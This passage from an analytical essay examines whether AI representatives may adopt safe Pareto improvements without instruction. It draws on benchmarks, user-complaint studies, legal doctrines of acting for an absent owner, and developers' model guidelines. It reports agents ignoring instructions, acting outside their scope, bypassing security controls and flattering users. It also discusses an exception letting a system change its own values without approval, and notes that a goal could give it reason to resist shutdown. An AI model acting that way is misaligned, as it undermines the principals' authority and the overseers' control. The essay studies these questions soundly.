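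The benchmark tests the easier part of keeping to a mandate, because the mandate's limits are explicit, the principal is always available, and the models never have to interpret an instruction that doesn't cover the situation. The scenarios are synthetic. Liu turned off extended reasoning in the models where it was optional and kept it low in the gpt-oss models. Liu also did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

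### What people object to when they delegate

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied complaints from real users, who, unlike Liu's simulated principal, have feelings about how their agents behave. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and searched them for *delegation failures*, cases in which an AI agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

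Several categories closely resemble the breaches of mandate that an unprompted SPI might involve:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the plan it had agreed or announced | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
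| Acted outside its role, for example by editing when told to advise | 0.8% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked too much. This fits the case for consulting the principal about an SPI that ends a dispute. But the complaints about needless questions show that a representative can also fail by asking too often, for example if it finds forty small SPIs a day and asks about each one.

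These shares don't show how common each failure is, because people choose what to post. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each user read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Their answers were unrelated to how often each category appeared on Reddit. An agent had deferred to its user against the evidence for 15 of the 17 people who rated that scenario, while 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control.

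The figure for bypassed controls may be low partly because users have trouble seeing when it happens. Users had more often experienced the failures they considered easy to notice, and they rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. A user can see flattery in the agent's replies but may never find out that the agent got around a control. Similarly, a founder who sees only that a dispute ended cheaply may never learn that her representative gave up her right to a public trial as part of an SPI.

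Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result as a success. This supports the view that people care about who made a decision as well as how it turned out.

None of this evidence comes from conflicts between principals. Most of the posts are about coding, where an unexpected action may break a program but there is no rival who might sue. Nearly half of the survey respondents worked in software engineering. Someone who resents an agent for rewriting a file might be less resentful of one that saved three million dollars, or more resentful because the stakes were higher.

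### Tests for commitments that rule out SPIs

Liu treats disobedience as a failure, and so do most of the users. The tests that the Center on Long-Term Risk is developing can count obedience as one. They look for what DiGiovanni calls SPI-incompatible behaviour, meaning behaviour that might unwisely prevent anyone from using an SPI later. The planned tests cover several kinds of failure:

- A model makes or recommends a commitment that may be incompatible with SPIs.
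- It doesn't suggest or use an SPI where one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of it.
- It rejects an SPI because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, or is too sure of its view on a question that experts dispute.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs, although it has good reason to and enough time.

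The first item includes commitments that the user specifically requested. Suppose the founder in the patent dispute tells her representative to set up an irrevocable contract under which it must sue if the talks fail, whatever anyone offers. A representative that does so obeys a lawful instruction but permanently rules out the retired judge, so the test could count its obedience as a failure. DiGiovanni doesn't defend this item separately from the wider argument for keeping SPIs available. The closest reason in the agenda is that humans, as well as AI systems, may hastily make crude commitments that rule out SPIs, and a user's request doesn't make such a commitment any easier to undo.

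A fair version of the test would distinguish between ways of handling the request. The representative could warn the founder that the contract would exclude cheaper ways to settle, then sign it if she insists. This would respect her authority while addressing the risk that she had overlooked something. Refusing to sign, or quietly adding an exception, would replace her judgment with the representative's. If a representative that warns and then obeys gets the same mark as one that signs without comment, a developer who trains models to pass the test may teach them to disobey.

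The item on failing to "suggest" or "use" an SPI has a similar problem. A representative can usefully tell the founder about the retired judge, but if it hires him, it has made her decision for her. A test that counts either as a success cannot show whether a model respects its mandate.

DiGiovanni plans to begin with ordinary conversations, then test negotiations between models that delegate to other models, and then use more realistic simulated environments. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a method for the early stages and roughly which failures are unambiguous. The agenda reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining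 situations, and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.

The tests focus on narrow mistakes because training models to avoid ruling out SPIs could have large, unwanted side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a model delaying commitments too long, including ones that would have supported an SPI. The founder's representative might put off accepting the retired judge while it looks for something better, and the lawsuit might start in the meantime.

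### Adoption without instruction

None of these studies measured how often a model adopts an SPI that nobody asked for. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the surrogate goal themselves. Liu's representatives can propose terms, share documents, ask, escalate or walk away, but no scenario offers them a harmless substitute for a conflict. DiGiovanni's planned test of whether models overlook an advisable SPI would come closest to measuring this, provided that the prompt doesn't mention SPIs and the scoring separates a proposal from a signed deal.

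In such a test, researchers could use the patent dispute, giving a model one of the founder's instructions, letting the talks fail, and including the retired judge's offer among many other messages. The model might overlook the offer, ask the founder about it, accept it without asking, or sue. Repeating the test with a broad instruction, no instruction about such offers, and a prohibition would show whether the model's choice depends on its mandate or only on the money saved. Adding a second judge who slightly favours one company would show whether the model notices that it is choosing between rival SPIs.

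None of these studies measured how principals react to an unprompted SPI either. Researchers could show people a record of a dispute that their representative had settled without asking them, then ask whether they would ratify the deal, both when they had won before the judge and when they had lost. Researchers could also give the same people another dispute to hand over and record whether people now told the representative to demand more.

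## Permission in advance and cases where the principal cannot be reached

A principal with another dispute to hand over can tell its representative in advance what to do about SPIs. The founder could let her representative adopt any SPI it finds, or forbid it from adopting any. Several rules fall between these two, and they lead to different results when the retired judge makes his offer.

| Rule | What the representative does about the retired judge | Main risk |
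|---|---|---|
| Free hand | Hires him | The founder would have refused |
| Standing permission with limits | Hires him if the deal falls within the limits | The founder drew the limits badly |
| Duty to propose | Tells the founder and waits for her answer | The offer lapses in the meantime |
| Power to act only if the founder is unreachable | Asks her if it can, and otherwise hires him | The representative gives up on reaching her too soon |
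| Ban | Sues | The company wastes three million dollars |

### Proposing and waiting

American lawyers already have a duty to propose. The official commentary to Rule 1.4 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules says that a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client what it contains, unless the client has already called such an offer acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. A client who doesn't want to be consulted about each offer can therefore give permission in advance.

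To make a useful proposal, the representative has to tell the founder how much she would save, that she would lose her appeal and her public hearing, whether another SPI would suit her better, and when the offer expires. If time is short, the representative could ask the other company for a *standstill agreement*, under which neither side sues for a week and no legal deadline runs out. The founder gives up little under such an agreement and it soon ends by itself, so it is much easier to justify without instruction than hiring the judge.

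Waiting can still be expensive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other company withdraws while the representative waits, and a 5% chance that the founder would object to the judge. A withdrawn offer is a loss only if she would have accepted it, so waiting costs 0.05 × 0.95 × $3 million = $142,500 on average. Acting at once costs, on average, 5% of the harm of hiring a judge she did not want, so waiting is better only if that harm is worth more than $2.85 million. Most companies with a mild preference for courts would put it far lower, but a founder who has sworn to sue might not.

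### When nobody is left to ask

The best argument against a flat ban comes from a case DiGiovanni imagines. Developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system, as a precaution, to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity. Adopting a surrogate goal might still protect what people cared about from later threats, but nobody is left to approve the change.

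DiGiovanni calls this *lock-out*, because an early decision has removed the option of using an SPI later. The proposed remedy is an exception to the rule. The system may change its values without approval if it is adopting a surrogate goal and cannot check in with humans. DiGiovanni thinks the exception would add very little risk of *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

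In milder cases, an enemy might jam the line between Alice and Aliceland's parliament for six hours, or two systems might have to settle a dispute in seconds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) considers AI systems that try to do what their overseers want, and treats failed consultation as one reason they might still end up in a conflict the overseers would not endorse. Such a system must also lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want, since otherwise it would avoid the conflict without having to ask.

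DiGiovanni's agenda aims to persuade developers to keep open the option of building surrogate goals into their systems, where this doesn't require expensive or far-reaching changes to training. It does not propose that they build in such goals now. One idea is a checklist of simple risk factors for lock-out that people and AI systems could consult before committing themselves. DiGiovanni considers this less controversial than asking developers to prioritize SPIs.

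Some readers of the agenda doubted that anyone needs to work on this yet. One asked why powerful AI systems would not discover SPIs themselves. DiGiovanni agreed that they probably would, but warned that people or earlier systems might have ruled SPIs out by then. This reply is especially strong if SPIs have been banned, since a system that understands them perfectly may still have to obey the ban. Another reader expected clever agents to follow a policy that makes threats against them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that the other side might already have committed to a threat because it expected a different policy.

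One weakness of the argument is that a ban on changing values blocks fewer safe Pareto improvements than it seems to. Renegotiation doesn't change anyone's values, and neither does a policy of conceding to harmless threats as if they were real. A system under the ban could adopt such a policy for a single dispute, unless another rule stopped it from making commitments.

The exception's other weakness is that it may apply too late. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, but the exception applies only once humans are out of reach. By then a war may have started and both sides may have made such commitments. The exception could still help against a new opponent, but the humans would do better to prepare for the conflict that cuts them off by approving a particular surrogate goal while they can still be asked.

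### Who decides that the exception applies

The system itself has to judge whether consultation is impossible, and a counterpart can influence that judgment. The counterpart might block communication with the principal, or invent a deadline as Liu's simulated counterparts did. Developers could reduce this risk by setting conditions that others can check later. For example, the system might have to try several named people through two separate channels, record each attempt, and disregard any deadline that the counterpart could extend.

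DiGiovanni's wording also leaves open which humans count. If the founder is on a plane but the developer's staff are at their desks, the system can still check in with humans. The staff could tell it whether a proposed surrogate goal looks dangerous, but they have no right to commit the founder's company.

The system must then distinguish a surrogate goal from any other change of values. Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is an aversion to platinum spheres of one exact size. A system could instead be given an aversion to losing computing power. Rivals could threaten to make a sphere or to take away computing power, and carrying out either threat might not harm the principal. But almost nobody makes platinum spheres of that size, while people shut down computers every day. A system averse to losing computing power would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even though someone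 could describe that aversion as a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni says that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, which is a reason not to leave this judgment to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark for AI research assistants, and one proposed task is to spot where a document confuses different notions of what an agent would have done without SPIs. A system needs the same skill to invent its own surrogate goal. If people approve the goal beforehand, the system only has to apply it.

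Even if a system is usually right about whether there is an emergency, most of its uses of the exception could be mistakes. Suppose it considers the exception on 10,000 occasions, only one of which is a real emergency, and wrongly sees an emergency on 1% of the others. If it also recognizes the real one, about 100 of its roughly 101 uses will be mistakes. The exception is still worth having if the one proper use prevents a catastrophe and each mistake only makes the system needlessly dislike platinum spheres for a few hours. It is much harder to defend if a mistake leaves the system with a lasting goal that nobody can remove.

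The risk grows with the number of systems that can act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that when several well-meaning agents each decide on their own judgment whether to launch an initiative, it goes ahead more often than it should. If twenty systems could each commit Aliceland, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An SPI that needs both sides' agreement is safer, because if each side has an independent 5% chance of wrongly agreeing, both will do so in only 1 case in 400. However, two copies of the same model may well make the same error.

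An exception also makes the rule harder to enforce. Under a flat ban, any unapproved change of values signals that something has gone wrong. With an exception, the developers must investigate whether the change was a proper surrogate goal and whether the system could have asked for permission first. They could limit the damage by requiring the change to expire as soon as contact returns, unless a person renews it.

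### Acting for someone who is absent

Courts faced similar problems long before AI. Under the English doctrine of *agency of necessity*, someone looking after another person's property may go beyond their authority in an emergency, but only if they cannot get instructions in time, there is a real need to act, and they act reasonably and in good faith for the owner. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes during a strike because they were starting to rot. The court held the company liable because it could have contacted the owner first.

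The founder's representative would fail for the same reason, since it could telephone her. It would also struggle to show a need to act. The tomatoes were rotting whatever the railway did, but a representative about to start a lawsuit can choose not to. Alice has a better case if Bobbesia's army is already moving and the enemy has cut her line to parliament. Even so, she would have to explain why a short truce was not enough.

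Shipping shows how an emergency power can turn into a standing permission. The master of a sinking ship may have to hire a salvor (a rescuer of ships and cargo) before anyone can reach the cargo's owners. English courts required proof of necessity before such a contract could bind those owners. The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 gave the master authority to sign for them without that proof. A common salvage contract, Lloyd's Open Form, leaves the price to an arbitrator, so the master commits absent owners to a private decision much as the founder's representative would. But the master of a sinking ship has little time to consult the owners, and shipowners and cargo owners can read the convention before a voyage.

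Civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend largely from Roman law, have a broader doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, or the management of another's affairs. In the usual example, a neighbour props up an absent owner's collapsing house and can then recover the cost. Under sections 677 to 683 of the German Civil Code, the manager must act in the owner's interest and in line with the owner's actual or presumed wishes, tell the owner as soon as practicable, and wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous. A manager who should have known that the owner would object is liable for the resulting damage.

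A representative could meet these conditions if its principal cannot be reached, delay is dangerous, and nothing suggests that the principal would refuse. The founder's representative should tell her and wait. Except in emergencies, then, the German rule amounts to a duty to propose. A prohibition normally rules out unprompted adoption altogether.

The German doctrine may also offer the counterpart less than it needs. It lets the manager claim expenses, but does not by itself bind the owner to a contract that the manager signs in the owner's name. French law requires the owner to honour commitments that a manager usefully made in the owner's interest. An AI representative has no money to be repaid, so the other company's concern is whether the founder must accept the verdict.

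### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI revised in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment where their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. If a founder has never mentioned private judges, her representative could cite good judgment as a reason to hire one, or human intent and oversight as a reason to ask her first.

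One of the new examples supports asking the principal first. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A representative could likewise assume that the founder wants to save money, but she can correct that assumption only if she hears about the judge before the representative signs.

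In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects systems that carry out tasks on their own to fill in details that their instructions leave out, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. According to Infobae, the October revision makes the control and reporting of side effects a "user-level" principle and gives clearer guidance on authorisation. The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) defines a user-level default as one that users or developers can override, but only explicitly. If that definition still holds, the founder can widen her representative's powers by saying so, and the representative should not infer wider powers from hints.

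Under the 2025 version, models also had to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and to do nothing if two of the most basic rules conflicted. In a negotiation, doing nothing has to include not starting a conflict with the other side. A representative that declines to hire the judge because it lacks authority, but then files an irreversible lawsuit, has taken care with only one of its two options.

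Such general guidance may not settle a hard case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they do not teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. In the retired judge's case, they do conflict. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the guidelines.

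Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals (Anthropic and the businesses and people who use Claude) have forbidden or would forbid if asked. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authority or decline to take part. Anthropic also advises caution about irreversible steps, since the moment before one is often the best time to stop for human confirmation. This guidance fits a duty to propose. The words "would forbid if asked" mean that a likely refusal is enough to rule out such an action, though likely consent does not necessarily authorise it.

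### The developer's permission and the principal's

DiGiovanni's exception lifts a restriction that the developer imposed, but it cannot by itself authorise a system to commit the founder's company. Similarly, a bank's software may allow transfers of up to ten million dollars, but this doesn't entitle a clerk to send that much of a customer's money. An unprompted change of goals therefore requires the developer to allow such changes and the principal to have authorised that particular one.

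OpenAI's order of authority could obscure the difference between an instruction the model must follow and the founder's own permission. The 2025 Model Spec ranks the instructions of a "developer", a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, above the user's. Suppose a software firm sells the founder a negotiating service and instructs the model to use a private judge whenever talks fail. If she then forbids private judges, the model may have to follow the firm, but that doesn't mean she agreed to give up a court hearing. A responsible firm would leave the choice to her, for example with a setting that stays off until she turns it on. If her own company built the service, it would be both developer and user, and the problem would disappear.

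### A sample standing permission

The founder might write the following permission for licence disputes:

1. If talks fail, you may agree to let a neutral judge decide the same claims, under the same law and on the same evidence, in place of a court. Do not do this in a dispute that I have publicly promised to take to court, and do not change your own goals.
2. You may spend up to $50,000 on each dispute. Sign nothing that could leave the company owing more than it could have owed after a lawsuit.
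3. Tell me and my deputy 24 hours before you sign, and go ahead if neither of us objects. If the other company is about to sue and you cannot reach either of us, you may sign at once.
4. Fix your demands before you offer the judge, and do not change them because of the answer. If the other company refuses, do what you would have done without this permission.
5. The company will honour the verdict, win or lose. I may withdraw this permission until you sign, but not afterwards.

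A representative with these instructions has the founder's permission to adopt the retired judge, even though she has never heard of him. Clause 1 covers him but excludes surrogate goals, lotteries and contracts with outside buyers. It does not guarantee a true SPI. If a private judge reaches the court's verdict 95% of the time, one dispute in twenty goes to the company that would have lost in court. The founder can accept that risk, which her representative could not have accepted for her without authority.

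Clause 1 doesn't settle which judge to use when each company prefers a different one. The founder could add that the representative should either pick at random from the judges both companies accept or ask her. The clause also protects only the wishes she thought of when she wrote it. If she forgot that two other firms are waiting to see whether she fights, the 24 hours' notice gives her a chance to remember.

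The limit on spending would achieve little without the second sentence of clause 2. A cap on fees alone would allow a contract with an outside buyer like the one in Chicken, which brings in money first and may leave a debt later. A cap on what the company could owe would block that contract if the debt exceeded the worst result in court.

Silence counts as approval under clause 3 only because the founder has agreed to this beforehand. The emergency power depends on the other company being about to sue, since the representative can always postpone its own lawsuit. The representative should check that the threat is real and ask for a standstill before using the power. Giving 24 hours' notice of very small SPIs would be excessive, so the founder could instead accept a weekly summary of any that cost less than $1,000 and neither end a dispute nor give up a right.

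Clause 4 applies participation independence and stops the representative from punishing a refusal or paying extra to avoid one. If the other company refuses the judge but suggests a panel of engineers, the representative can treat this as a new proposal and check it against clause 1. If the panel would apply engineering custom instead of patent law, the permission doesn't cover it, and the founder has to decide.

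With clause 5, the founder gives up the chance to see the verdict before deciding whether to ratify. The promise is useful only if the other company knows about it, so she should show the company clauses 1 and 5, though she can keep her spending limit private. But the company may then hold out for a lower licence fee. She could wait until the talks have failed to show them, but that would work best in her first dispute.
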